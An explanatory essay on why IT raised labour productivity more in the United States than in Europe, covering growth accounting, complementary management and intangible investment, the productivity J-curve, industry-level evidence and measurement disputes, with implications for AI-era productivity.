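# Why the same digital technology raised productivity more in the United States than in Europe, and what that implies for national power in the age of AI

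## The puzzle of unequal gains, and the idea of complementary investment

Output per hour, or labour productivity, is the value of the goods and services an economy produces divided by the hours its people work. Over the long run it limits what a country can consume, invest or spend on its armed forces without working longer. For decades after the Second World War, Western Europe raised its output per hour faster than the United States did and closed much of a wide gap. The catching-up stopped in the mid-1990s, and the gap then began to widen. Computers, business software and the internet were spreading through offices and shops at the time, and economists have argued about the connection ever since. People who study national power have lately joined the argument because AI is now spreading through the same workplaces, and whatever held Europe back with computers may hold it back again.

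Output per hour rose 85% in the United States and 29% in the euro area between 1995 and 2025, according to *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI use on both sides of the Atlantic. In *Americans Do IT Better*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) point out that information technology (IT), meaning computers, communications equipment and software, was available around the world at broadly similar prices, and they call Europe's weaker gains from it a major puzzle.

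The 85% probably overstates the contrast. It comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose best-known series leaves out government and farming, while the European figure comes from the European Central Bank (ECB) and seems to cover the whole economy. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, output per hour across the whole American economy rose from $50.8 in 1995 to $84.1 in 2024 at constant prices, or about 66%. Its growth rate for the 27 countries of the European Union, 1.1% a year, compounds to about 37% over the same period. For 1995 to 2019, the ECB (2024) found a rise of about 50% in the United States and 28% in the euro area. On these whole-economy figures, the American gain was still nearly double the European one, rather than triple. Bergeaud (2024) estimates that the two regions started almost level in 1995, at $47.1 of output per hour in the euro area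 and $46.6 in the United States, and puts the American lead at 18% by 2019 and more than 20% in 2023.

### What growth accountants count

Economists who want to know where growth in output per hour came from split it in two. Capital deepening is growth in the amount of capital per hour worked: more machines, buildings and software for each worker to use. Total factor productivity is the part of growth left over after the accountant has counted the growth of labour and capital. In a formula:

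growth of output per hour = s × (growth of capital per hour) + growth of total factor productivity

Here s is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose s is one third, capital per hour grows by 3% in a year, and output per hour grows by 2%. Capital deepening then accounts for one percentage point of the growth in output per hour, and total factor productivity accounts for the other. Nobody observes total factor productivity directly, and the economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance". According to the OECD, measured total factor productivity includes technical progress, better organisation, the movement of resources between firms and industries, and measurement errors.

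The split works well enough when a firm buys a second lorry, but less well when a technology changes how the firm operates. A general-purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or computing, is used by most industries, keeps improving, and prompts further innovation in the industries that adopt it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) takes this definition from earlier work by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. It stresses that such technologies need heavy spending on top of the equipment, because firms must devise new processes, train workers and give managers time to learn.

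Bloom and colleagues cite the example of American banks in the 1980s. Cash machines reduced the need for tellers. Personal computers let branch staff sell mortgages, loans and insurance, which had been the manager's job, and regional managers could monitor their branches remotely. In addition to buying the technology, the banks cut the number of branch managers, changed everyone else's duties and reorganised the work of their senior staff.

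Complementary investment is spending or reorganisation that raises the return on a technology. Much of it creates intangible capital, meaning lasting productive assets without physical form, such as software, data, research, design, brands, training and organisation. Some of it is physical, such as the new floor plan a factory needed when it replaced its steam engine with electric motors.

### A formula for complementarity

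Bloom and colleagues put the idea into a production function, a formula that links a firm's output to its inputs:

Q = A × O^a × C^(c + σO) × L^(l − σO) × K^k × M^m

Q is output, C the firm's stock of IT, L its labour, K its other capital and M the materials it buys from other firms. O is a management score, measured from people management practices, meaning how a firm hires, rewards, promotes and dismisses. A stands for everything else that makes one firm more efficient than another. The exponent on an input is an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the firm has 1% more of that input and the same amount of all the others.

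The key exponent here is the one on IT, which equals a base value, c, plus the management score, O, multiplied by a number σ (sigma). If σ is zero, management doesn't affect what a firm gets from IT. If σ is positive, IT does more for output in firms with higher scores. The exponent on labour falls by the same σO, so the sum of the exponents stays the same. Good management therefore shifts weight from labour to IT without giving big firms any extra advantage from their size. The exponent a may be zero, in which case management has no separate effect. The score has no natural unit, so doubling every firm's score would halve σ and leave their product unchanged.

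As an invented example, suppose c and σ are both 0.01, and one firm scores 1 on management while another scores 4. The IT elasticity is then 0.02 in the low-scoring firm and 0.05 in the high-scoring firm. If both double their IT and change nothing else, output rises by about 1.4% in the low-scoring firm (a factor of 2^0.02) and 3.5% in the high-scoring firm (a factor of 2^0.05). If IT kept getting cheaper and each firm doubled its stock five times, the total gains would be about 7% and 19%.

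In practice, firms choose how much IT to have. A firm that maximises profit buys IT until the last unit adds as much revenue as it costs. Under this formula, one more unit of IT adds (IT elasticity × revenue) ÷ C to revenue. Setting that equal to the yearly cost of a unit shows that the firm should spend a share of its revenue on IT equal to its IT elasticity. The low-scoring firm will therefore spend 2% of its revenue on IT and the high-scoring firm 5%. By the same rule, each firm spends a share of its revenue on wages equal to its labour elasticity. If that elasticity is 0.30 for the low-scoring firm and 0.27 for the high-scoring firm, and both face the same wages and IT prices, the high-scoring firm ends up with nearly 2.8 times as much IT per hour of labour.

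A statistician comparing the two firms would correctly record that one invested far more in IT, but the low-scoring firm already has the right amount for the way it is run. Suppose it has the same revenue as its rival, and a subsidy or a consultant leads it to match the rival's IT stock, which is two and a half times its own. Its output would rise by about 1.8%, but its IT bill would rise by an amount equal to 3% of revenue. The difference in investment reflects a difference in management, so a policy aimed at investment would lose money.

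The same difference can also show up as total factor productivity. When the high-scoring firm gains 3.5% from doubling its IT, an accountant who gives IT a 2% weight in every firm will attribute 1.4 points of the gain to capital deepening and count the remaining 2.1 points or so as total factor productivity. An accountant who uses the firm's own 5% weight will attribute the whole gain to capital deepening, and neither accountant records management separately.

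Estimating σ is also difficult because, if every firm always held exactly the IT that its management justified, IT and management would rise and fall together, and output data could not separate their effects. Bloom and colleagues can still estimate it because firms make mistakes, adjust slowly and meet unexpected falls in price, so their IT varies for reasons other than management. They also check whether firms with higher management scores hold more IT, as the rule above implies. In data on firms operating in Europe, they find a positive σ.

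### Practices that pay only in combination

If better management makes computers more valuable, and management practices are no secret, it is odd that firms do not copy them. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, two Stanford economists, gave what is now the standard explanation. *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990) modelled the change from mass production to flexible factories, which make many products, respond quickly to the market, and combine advanced equipment with new forms of organisation. Their model dropped the usual assumption that a firm can improve by small, smooth steps.

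Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, explain for a wider audience that activities are complements if doing more of some raises the return on doing more of the rest. The gain from increasing all of them at once is therefore at least as large as the sum of the gains from increasing each alone, and usually larger, so a set of changes can be profitable even if each one would lose money on its own.

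*Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Porter and Siggelkow, 2008) uses the example of a chain of clothes shops. Daily deliveries are of little use to shops that can order stock only once a week, and daily ordering is worth less when the lorries come once a week. Neither is much use unless the tills record each sale as it happens, because otherwise the shop does not know what to order. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chain makes a profit of 100 a year. Profit falls to 98 with the new tills alone, 98 with daily ordering alone, and 97 with daily deliveries alone. A careful manager who tries one change at a time and keeps only what works will therefore keep none of them, even though all three together would raise profit to 110.

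Porter and Siggelkow picture such a firm as standing on a peak in a landscape where height represents performance. Any single step leads downhill, although there may be a higher peak some distance away, and the more a firm's activities interact, the more peaks there are. They contrast this with generic activities, such as using computers for accounting, which have the same best form for nearly every firm. Because every firm has reason to adopt a generic activity, it gives none of them a lasting advantage. This makes much of the puzzle less strange, since firms everywhere could and did buy computers, but each had to work out for itself the weekly or daily rhythm of the business around them.

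Knowing which combination of practices would perform better does not help a firm all that much. Milgrom and Roberts observe that firms can seldom change everything at once, so they reform piece by piece, and performance may be much worse than before until the last piece is in place. Before that happens, managers may lose their nerve and go back to the old way.

Milgrom and Roberts had Japan in mind. Foreign companies had imported single features of Japanese business, often with poor results, because each feature drew its value from the others and from Japan's laws, politics and demography. Companies that adopted many features at roughly the same time sometimes did well. By 1990 Japan's income per head had overtaken America's, by their figures, but the conditions that had suited the Japanese system were already changing, and they thought that Japan might have to replace much of it at once.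 Japanese output per hour fell from 73% of the American level in 2000 to 62% in 2024, according to the OECD. That decline had many causes, but it is a reminder that practices that suit one period very well can suit the next one badly, and the theory applies to American practices too.

One result in the 1994 essay is especially relevant to Europe. When something favours one activity, as the falling price of IT favoured computing, a firm that can adjust everything will expand all the complements, because expanding each one raises the return on the others. If the firm cannot adjust one of them, it will expand the rest by less. So if freedom to dismiss workers is one of the complements, a law that makes dismissal slow and costly could reduce investment in computers.

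That proviso is the approach's main weakness, because once an economy has pulled ahead, an observer can call anything its firms do differently complementary. Porter and Siggelkow add that whether two activities are complements may depend on a third, as daily orders and daily deliveries depend on the tills, so a pattern found in one industry may not hold in another. Researchers can test the idea only if they name the practices in advance and measure them, which Bloom and colleagues set out to do with their management score.

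### Costs that a firm pays once

Intangible capital has another property, related to size, that could favour the United States. A second copy of a program costs almost nothing, whereas a second lorry costs as much as the first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Jonathan Haskel and Stian Westlake, who say that intangible assets tend to involve sunk costs (which a firm can't recover), scalability, spillovers to other firms, and synergies with other assets.

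Some scalable investments are worthwhile only for a firm with a large market. Suppose a retailer can commission stock-control software for $50 million, and the software will save $30,000 in each shop. With 500 shops, the software costs $100,000 a shop, so the retailer would lose money. With 5,000 shops, it costs $10,000 a shop, and the retailer gains $100 million. Management methods scale in much the same way. A bonus scheme, for example, takes effort to design and test but relatively little to apply in another branch.

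Europe has plenty of customers, so the argument depends on how far a firm can use the same software and methods across European borders. A firm incurs part of the fixed cost again in each country where it must translate the product, rewrite employment contracts or satisfy another regulator.

Spillovers work in the opposite direction. A European retailer can copy what an American one does, or license the software, without paying to invent it. Synergies limit this advantage of moving second, because a chain that licenses the software but still orders once a week is in the same position as the chain that bought the new tills and saw its profit fall.

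### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment also takes up staff time, and the national accounts don't count most of what it produces. Brynjolfsson and colleagues built a theory of productivity statistics on this fact. They were responding to a problem the economist Robert Solow pointed out in 1987, some two decades into business computing, when he remarked that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

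Suppose a firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a day, and it moves ten of them off production to redesign its work around a new computer system. Daily output drops to 90 units while the firm still employs 100 people, so measured output per worker falls by 10%. The ten are producing a better process, but statisticians don't count that as output. A year or two later they return to production, and the firm makes 115 units a day. The statistics now overstate productivity, because they leave the new process out of the firm's capital and attribute the whole improvement to total factor productivity. On a graph, measured productivity first dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly like a letter J.

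Electricity followed a similar path. According to *Artificial intelligence*, an essay from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, productivity in American factories stayed flat for more than two decades after electric power arrived. It rose sharply only after managers rebuilt their production lines around machinery that could be moved.

The theory also yields an expression for the size of the error. For a single technology it is:

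true minus measured growth of total factor productivity = h × i × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Here i is visible investment in the technology as a share of output, and h is the value of the hidden investment that goes with each dollar of visible investment. Suppose each dollar spent on IT comes with three dollars of hidden investment, and visible IT investment is 1% of output. In the early years, investment grows by 20% a year and the stock of capital by 8%. The error is 3 × 0.01 × 0.12, so the official figures understate growth by 0.36 percentage points a year, which is a lot when total factor productivity seldom grows by much more than 1%. Later, investment has reached 2% of output but grows by only 3% a year, while the stock still grows by 8%. The official figures now overstate growth by 0.3 points a year. The error disappears once investment and the stock grow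 at the same rate, although firms may be making as much hidden investment as before.

The three economists used stock market values to estimate h, which cannot be observed directly. If investors value firms that own many computers at far more than their recorded assets, the excess may be the value of hidden capital. Earlier work by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang had found as much as $11.8 of market value for each dollar of computer capital, with a wide margin of error. In the published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculate that total factor productivity in the United States was 15.9% above the official figure by the end of 2017, after allowing for intangibles tied to computer hardware and software.

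That number is uncertain because it rests on the assumptions that firms are competitive and share prices are correct. A company with a near-monopoly would also be worth far more than its recorded assets, and the method would count its market power as hidden capital. Many technology companies may have this kind of market power.

The J-curve could explain the gap between America and Europe in two ways. Europe might have begun the reorganisation later, so its measured growth would be low for a while and then recover, but thirty years is a long delay, even compared with electricity. Or American firms might have invested more in unmeasured intangibles from the start. Official figures would then have missed some American output in the years when those intangibles accumulated fastest, and the true American lead would have opened earlier than the published one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote with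 AI in mind and expected it to produce the same dip and rise in measured productivity.

### The rival explanations

Bloom and colleagues sort the possible explanations of the gap into two classes. One concerns the country: the United States may have had stronger competition, lighter regulation, more risk capital, a better-educated or younger workforce, or more space. The other concerns the firms and how their managers run them. Both can be true, but we can tell them apart by looking at how American companies perform abroad. If a company succeeds with IT because of conditions at home, it should lose that advantage in a subsidiary in Birmingham or Lyon, but if it succeeds because of its own practices, it should keep at least some of the advantage there.

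In the formula, the management explanation is that American firms had a higher O, so the same IT raised their output more and they bought more of it. A broader explanation is intangible capital, which includes management practices but also software, data, training and brands. If this broader explanation is right, the American lead in total factor productivity should shrink when accountants add spending on these assets to the capital stock.

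Market size and rules could matter in several ways at once, because they affect how many customers share the cost of a program, how much pressure competitors put on an inefficient firm, and what a manager is free to change. The Banque de France reports that the gap with the United States varies a good deal among EU economies, which is hard to explain if we treat Europe as a single slow-moving block.

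Another possible explanation, perhaps the simplest, is the size of the technology sector. Output per hour rose very fast in the industries that make computers, chips and software, so a country with more of those industries will see its average productivity grow faster even if its shops and banks use IT no better than anyone else's. Bick and colleagues note that earlier research traced the American lead to both the production and the spread of IT, which call for quite different policies.

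The last candidate explanation is mismeasurement beyond the J-curve. To compare countries, statisticians convert currencies at purchasing power parities, exchange rates that make the same basket of goods cost the same everywhere. At constant prices, they compare countries in one year and use each country's own growth rates to extend the comparison to other years. At current prices, they make a new comparison each year. The two methods give different results when a country specialises in products that keep getting cheaper. If a chip maker doubles its production while its price halves, its output doubles at constant prices but stays the same at current prices. Some of the gain has gone to its customers, including European ones, through lower prices. The OECD refers readers to a 2026 dispute about this, which included Seth Ackerman's *Europe's productivity keeps outpacing the US*. The OECD judges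 that the United States ranks above the EU whichever year's prices one uses, but that the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Ireland distorts the comparison in Europe's favour. Its recorded output per hour rose from $42.5 in 1995 to $135.7 in 2024, in good part because foreign technology and drug companies keep their intellectual property and book their revenues there, and its figures are included in the euro-area total. American statisticians have long made larger adjustments than most Europeans for improvements in computer quality, which raises measured American growth. Bloom and colleagues report that Mary O'Mahony and Bart van Ark checked for this in 2003 by applying common adjustments for quality, software and demand to the same industries in the United States and the European Union. American productivity still grew at a different rate from Europe's.

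## Evidence from national and industry accounts

O'Mahony and van Ark could make that check because researchers had begun to assemble figures on output, hours and capital for matching industries in Europe and the United States. The main collection today is EU KLEMS, a database named for the inputs it covers (capital, labour, energy, materials and services). Most economists who compare European and American industries use some edition of it, so they disagree largely because they choose different years, countries and industries.

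### From income shares to a residual

To isolate IT's contribution, statisticians have to split capital deepening by type of capital, because computers lose value much faster than office buildings. They weight each type by its share of income, which they estimate from what it costs to use for a year. A $1 million building that stands for decades might cost $60,000 a year to use, whereas $1 million of computers that are obsolete in four years costs more than $250,000. IT therefore has a much larger weight than its share of the capital stock would suggest.

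growth of output per hour = s(IT) × growth of IT per hour + s(other) × growth of other capital per hour + improvement in labour quality + growth of total factor productivity

Here s(IT) and s(other) are the two income shares. If IT's share is 4% and the stock of IT per hour grows by 13% a year, IT adds 0.52 percentage points to growth. Labour quality reflects changes in the mix of workers by characteristics such as education and age. Total factor productivity is again the residual.

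Gordon and Sayed (2020), in *Transatlantic Technologies*, made this calculation for the United States and for ten western European countries combined, including Britain, for 1977 to 2015. They covered the market economy, which excludes government, education, health care and real estate. Between 1995 and 2005, output per hour grew by 2.89% a year in the United States and 1.61% in Europe, a gap of 1.28 points. IT capital deepening contributed 0.80 points in the United States and 0.37 in Europe, which accounts for a third of the gap. Total factor productivity contributed 1.46 and 0.48 points, which accounts for about three quarters. These shares add up to more than the whole gap because other capital and labour quality contributed slightly more in Europe.

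Estimates of growth in output per hour are more reliable than estimates of how that growth divides between capital and the residual. The latter are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. EU KLEMS had no American series for IT's contribution before 1999, so Gordon and Sayed reconstructed the earlier years from spending figures and price indices. They estimate that from 2005 to 2015 American total factor productivity grew 0.57% a year in the whole economy but fell 0.17% a year in the market economy. Both figures can be right only if total factor productivity grew quickly in government offices, schools, hospitals and real estate, which is hard to believe.

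### Making IT and using it

The accounts record the gains from making IT in the few industries that produce it, and the gains from using IT in all other industries, where they appear partly as capital deepening and partly as total factor productivity.

Van Ark, O'Mahony and Timmer (2008), in *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States*, attributed the gap to the slower emergence of a knowledge economy in Europe. They traced the shortfall of 1995 to 2005 mainly to market services such as retail, wholesale and finance, and also to lower IT investment and a smaller IT-producing sector. Mc Morrow, Röger and Turrini (2008), economists at the European Commission, found that most of the gap in total factor productivity came from IT manufacturing and a few service industries, above all retail and wholesale. Europe did considerably better in some network utilities.

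Gordon and Sayed separate the IT-producing industries from the rest, which they divide by how much of each industry's investment went into IT in the early 1990s. Output per hour grew at these rates (% a year):

| Industries | US 1977–95 | US 1995–2005 | US 2005–15 | Europe 1977–95 | Europe 1995–2005 | Europe 2005–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1.11 | 2.17 | 0.87 | 2.21 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
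| IT-producing | 4.90 | 8.04 | 4.04 | 3.40 | 4.08 | 2.43 |
| IT-using | 0.78 | 2.23 | 0.46 | 2.52 | 1.34 | 0.82 |
| Other | 0.91 | 1.20 | 0.81 | 1.74 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

IT producers grew fastest in both regions, but they are a small part of either economy. Multiplying an industry's American lead in growth by its share of the American market economy gives a rough estimate of its contribution to the overall gap. In wholesale and retail, output per hour grew by 4.33% a year in the United States and 1.81% in Europe between 1995 and 2005. The industry has a 19% share of the market economy, so it accounts for about 0.48 points of the gap. In computer hardware manufacturing, the growth rates were 17.57% and 4.78%, but the industry has only a 3% share, so it accounts for about 0.38 points. Professional and administrative services add 0.27 points and finance 0.15. These four industries add up to the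 entire gap of 1.28 points, and the leads and lags of the others roughly cancel out. By this estimate, services that used IT contributed about 0.9 points of the American lead, and hardware makers about 0.4.

### Whether IT did more than the equipment itself

If a computer is just another machine, industries that use a lot of IT should show faster growth in output per hour after 1995 but no extra growth in total factor productivity. Gordon and Sayed tested this on 27 industries (26 in Europe), comparing each industry's growth with its earlier rate. They ranked the industries by IT's share of investment in 1991–95, before the surge, so the surge could not have affected the ranking.

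Growth in output per hour rose by 1.64 points a year more in American IT-using industries than in other American industries, and growth in total factor productivity by 1.34 points more, though the second estimate is only marginally significant. In services alone, the extra rise in output per hour was 2.41 points. The corresponding European figures for the whole economy were 0.09 and 0.46 points, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. This pattern would appear if American firms were reorganising around their computers while European firms were mostly installing them. It would also appear if American firms were building up more unmeasured software, training and organisation, because the accounts count the return on unmeasured capital as total factor productivity. The two explanations may describe the same thing.

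Gordon and Sayed also tried to separate how much IT each region added from how much growth it got from that IT. Their equation for the United States predicted growth of 2.20% a year for 1995–2005, close to the actual 2.17%. Replacing the American figures for IT with European ones lowered the prediction to 1.96%. Keeping the American IT but using the European response to it gave 1.78%, and using European figures for both gave 1.69%. Europe's weaker response to IT therefore lowered its growth more than its smaller quantity of IT did. Europe's actual growth was only 1.26%, however, so IT as the equation measures it does not explain nearly half of the gap in the whole economy.

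Some of the American industries with the fastest productivity growth hardly added any IT. Output per hour in petroleum refining grew by 11% a year in the United States while it fell slightly in Europe, and in farming it grew by 7.3% a year in the United States and 3.5% in Europe. Gordon and Sayed list seven such industries and warn against crediting computers with the whole productivity revival.

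### The end of the surge

The surge stopped after 2005. Productivity growth in the American services that used IT most fell from 2.86% a year to 0.52%, and in the equivalent European services from 0.77% to 0.52%. In market services as a whole, the two regions were almost level in 2005–15, at 0.65% and 0.63%. A retailer can computerise its stock control only once, and Gordon and Sayed conclude that IT likewise gave the United States a one-time rise in the level of output per hour, which took about a decade to work through.

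Europe's slowdown compared with its own past is separate from its gap with the United States. Europe's productivity growth slowed most in farming, mining, manufacturing, construction and utilities, where it fell from 3.22% a year before 1995 to 0.85% after 2005.

If Europe had been on a J-curve that started late, its productivity growth would have surged at some point in these years. In 2007, Robert Inklaar and colleagues expected European firms to invest more in IT and growth to recover. Gordon and Sayed's data run for another eight years and show no recovery, which counts against the idea that Europe was just a few years behind.

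### Draghi and the technology sector

Mario Draghi, a former president of the ECB, seemed to overturn this account in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission. He wrote that, excluding the technology sector, the EU's productivity growth over the past twenty years would have been about the same as America's. ITIF (2024), an American think tank that favours technology-led growth, quoted the passage as conventional wisdom. If Draghi is right, European shops, banks and offices used IT about as well as American ones, and Europe's problem was that it had no Microsoft or Google.

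Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of period. In 1995–2005 the IT-producing industries account for roughly 0.4 points of the 1.28-point gap, or a little under a third, by the arithmetic above. In 2005–15 the gap in the market economy was only 0.14 points. Hardware accounts for about 0.12 points and information and communications for another 0.07, so without these industries Europe would have grown slightly faster than the United States. A twenty-year window that ends shortly before 2024 includes all of 2005–15 and little or none of the late 1990s. Draghi's claim therefore fairly describes the period he chose, but not the years when the gap first opened.

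Most of the recent gap in productivity growth between the United States and the euro area also arose outside the technology sector. *Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework* (van Ark, 2026) divides the market economy into 57 industries and finds that output per hour grew by 2.4% a year in the United States and 0.3% in the euro area between 2018 and 2025. Industries that make digital equipment or services account for more than a third of the gap, though they make up only 12% of the economy in the United States and 8% in the euro area. Retail and wholesale, professional services and administrative services account for close to 40%.

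Three studies suggest that Europe's productivity growth has lagged mainly because growth within its industries was weak, rather than because it has the wrong mix of industries. Gordon and Sayed gave Europe the American mix, kept Europe's own growth rate in each industry, and found that European growth in 1995–2005 would have risen only from 1.26% to 1.28%. By van Ark's similar calculation, the mix explains only about a fifth of the gap since 2018. *Documenting the Widening Transatlantic Gap* (Bock, Elewa and colleagues, 2024), a brief from the French research institute OFCE, also found that weak growth within industries held the euro area back.

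Leaving out the technology industries altogether can give a very different answer from giving Europe America's mix of industries. Europe's technology sector was smaller and also grew more slowly, and changing the mix while keeping European growth rates corrects only for size. European Commission (2024) slides on 2000 to 2019 attribute the larger American contribution of IT manufacturing and services to both their size and their growth. So Draghi can be right that the technology sector explained most of the gap in his period, while van Ark is right that copying America's mix of industries would gain Europe little.

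Europe's weakness in technology has also shifted from hardware to software and information services. In 1995–2005 Europe fell far behind the United States in hardware but nearly matched it in information and communications, which includes software and telecoms, with growth of 3.84% a year against 4.04%. Between 2018 and 2025 output per hour in programming, consultancy and information services grew by 10.3% a year in the United States and 1.5% in the euro area. This group accounts for about a fifth of the total gap.

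The definition of the technology sector is somewhat arbitrary. Jonathan Haskel (2024), in a blog post on what Europe would gain from a technology sector like America's, separates computer manufacturing and information services from "everything else", but the official category of information services includes film-making. An online shop counts as retail and a web-hosting company as information services, even if one firm runs both on the same software. Bruegel objected that Draghi's report treats digital technology as a sector when it is a general-purpose technology, and the industry figures support this. Even in services outside the IT sector, American gains have shifted towards higher-skill work. *Mid-Tech Europe* (Nikolov, Simons and colleagues, 2026) found that IT, professional services and finance led the growth of total factor productivity in the United States in 2013–2019, while lower-skill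 services led it in the EU.

### Intangible investment

Part of the residual may be intangible capital that the national accounts leave out. The accounts already count software, databases and research as investment, but they treat most spending on design, brands, training and organisation as a current cost. In 2005, Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel proposed counting this spending as investment too, which raises measured output in the year of the spending and adds to the capital stock in later years. Corrado, Haskel, Cecilia Jona-Lasinio and others later built comparable estimates for Europe and the United States.

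Van Ark uses these wider estimates for nine EU countries and the United States. In both places, intangible capital contributed more to growth after the 2008 financial crisis than before it, but its contribution was substantially smaller in Europe. Total factor productivity in the nine countries grew by 0.7% a year in 1996–2007 and 0.2% in 2011–2021. On similarly broad measures, American total factor productivity grew by 0.4% a year in 2012–2017 and 0.9% in 2017–2024. Counting intangibles explains part of the American lead, but the unexplained part has recently grown. Van Ark also finds that intangible assets raise productivity more in combination than separately, as the theory of complementarity predicts, although he notes that these regressions cannot establish cause.

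Bock and colleagues report that the United States and the euro area both spent around 13% of private value added on tangible investment in 2019, but IT equipment made up 15% of that investment in the United States and 6.6% in the euro area. They also report that investment in IT equipment per job was five times higher in the United States, and intangible capital about 3.5 times higher.

Both ratios are smaller when recalculated, though the American advantage is still very large. The EU KLEMS spending totals in the same brief imply about €199 billion of American investment in IT equipment and €66 billion in the euro area, or three to one. The two economies had similar numbers of jobs, so the ratio per job is only a little higher. The ratio of five comes from dividing €2,500 per American job by €500, the bottom of a European range of €500 to €700, at constant 2015 prices. Using the top of that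 range gives 3.6. Constant prices widen the difference if American statisticians record faster falls in the price of computers, and Bock and colleagues assume that the two sides measure prices equally well. Adding software and databases, which the brief lists under intangibles, lowers the ratio of total IT spending to about 2.5. Bock and colleagues' own figures for intangible capital are €79,000 per American job and €28,000 per European job, a ratio of 2.8.

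Some of the American lead in intangible investment may be an artefact of how the researchers measure organisation. They add a firm's spending on management consultants to part of its executives' pay, so a country that pays its executives more seems to invest more. This measure of organisation accounts for about two fifths of the gap. American cloud companies also serve European customers from equipment in the United States, so the accounts record capital that European workers use as American.

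Low investment in intangibles does not easily explain France's slower productivity growth. French firms invested about as large a share of their value added in intangible assets as American firms did, roughly 22% in 2019, yet output per hour grew by 0.9% a year in France between 2000 and 2019 and by 1.5% in the United States. Gelman (2024), in *The Widening Productivity Gap and the Underperformance of ICT-Intensive Sectors in France*, another OFCE study, finds a gap of 0.5 percentage points a year since 1995. Slower growth in IT equipment per hour worked accounts for 0.2 points, other tangible capital for another 0.2, and total factor productivity and intangibles for 0.1 each, while labour quality offsets 0.1. Capital therefore explains most of the gap and total factor productivity little of it, nearly the reverse of Gordon and Sayed's result for ten countries. The difference in countries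 and years may explain some of this contrast, but it also suggests that the split depends heavily on the data.

### Prices, hours and banks

Suppose a factory sells the same number of computers this year as last, at the same price, but each is twice as fast. A statistician who adjusts fully for quality records that the price halved and output doubled, while one who makes no adjustment records no change. Van Ark thinks the larger American adjustments may have overstated how much the productivity gap with Europe widened. Larger adjustments also raise the measured output of computer makers and the measured IT stock of their customers, so less of the customers' growth is attributed to total factor productivity.

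Measured output in finance is doubtful for a different reason. Banks charge for much of their work through the difference between the interest they receive and pay, so statisticians have to estimate how much service they provide. A bank that widens its margin by lending to riskier borrowers can appear to have produced more, and banks did a lot of such lending before 2008.

Neither objection eliminates the 1995–2005 gap. Giving American hardware makers and financial firms the European growth rates would reduce it from 1.28 points to about 0.75, and most of the rest would come from retail, wholesale and business services. The criticism of prices weakens claims about the technology sector, where quality changes fastest, more than claims about shops.

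Countries also record working hours differently. An error that stays the same from year to year distorts the level of output per hour but not its growth. A change in who works can alter both. Between 2000 and 2019, employment per head rose in the euro area and fell slightly in the United States. If the new European workers were less productive than average, they pulled the average down. The Banque de France's *Revisiting the European performance gap vis-à-vis the United States* (2025) attributes only part of the gap to this effect, because output per person of working age also fell behind in the largest EU countries.

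Purchasing power parities are the biggest problem in comparing productivity levels. Gelman's figures, at 2015 parities, show a decline similar to Bergeaud's, with euro-area output per hour falling from 98% of the American level in 1995 to 82% in 2019. In the Penn World Table, an academic database that links price comparisons from successive years, the euro area has been at around 80–90% of the American level since the early 2000s, and the gap has widened much less. The difference may come from American specialisation in products that keep getting cheaper, from inconsistencies between national price indices, or from both.

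Uncounted intangible investment has the opposite effect, because American firms probably make more of it. Van Ark, like most researchers on the subject, concludes that mismeasurement is real but too small to explain most of the divergence.

### The figures to late 2026

The dispute about parities matters less for the recent widening of the gap, because the latest price comparison dates from 2021. On van Ark's figures, in 2024 dollars, an hour of work in 2018 produced $88 in the United States and $79 in the euro area. France ($89), the Netherlands ($90) and Germany ($91) were slightly ahead of the United States. By 2025, output per hour had risen to $102 in the United States and $81 in the euro area. France was still at $89, while the Netherlands and Germany were both at $94. The gap between the United States and the euro area grew from $9 to $21 in seven years, though some of the increase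 may reflect the disruption of the pandemic.

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Gordon and Sayed found growth of only 0.86% a year for 2005–15. Their market economy covers a different set of industries from the Bureau's series, but the gap is too large for definitions alone to explain. They interpreted the slowdown after 2005 as part of a long decline in the power of innovation to raise productivity. Their account of the first IT surge may still be right despite the American recovery, but the forecast that seemed to follow from it looks much weaker.

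The Atlantic Council's *To bridge the transatlantic productivity divide, Europe needs structural reforms—and AI* attributes up to a quarter of American economic growth in 2025 to spending on IT and AI. Without that spending, the economy would have grown by 1.65%, about the same as the EU's 1.6%. Unlike Draghi's similar claim about productivity, these figures measure total output, which also grows when people work more hours. Money spent on building a data centre is weak evidence of how productively anyone will use it.

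### What the residual cannot identify

Bock and colleagues call capital the driving force of the divergence, but growth accounting cannot establish that, because firms buy more capital when something else makes it profitable. Suppose that capital earns a third of income and that total factor productivity improves by 1% a year. The improvement makes extra machines profitable, so firms buy them until capital grows as fast as output. Output per hour then grows by 1.5% a year, since 1.5 = 1 + ⅓ × 1.5. Growth accounting credits 0.5 points of this to capital deepening, although only total factor productivity changed independently.

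One remedy is to measure capital against output instead of hours. Rearranging the formula gives:

growth of output per hour = (growth of total factor productivity + s × growth of the capital–output ratio) ÷ (1 − s)

In the example, the capital–output ratio is constant, so the whole 1.5% is now attributed to total factor productivity. Van Ark reports that John Fernald, Robert Inklaar and Dimitrije Ruzic used this approach in 2025 and traced Europe's slowdown mainly to total factor productivity, with too little investment playing a much smaller part. This approach still assumes that the residual is independent of investment, but Gordon and Sayed's results suggest that some of the US residual came from IT.

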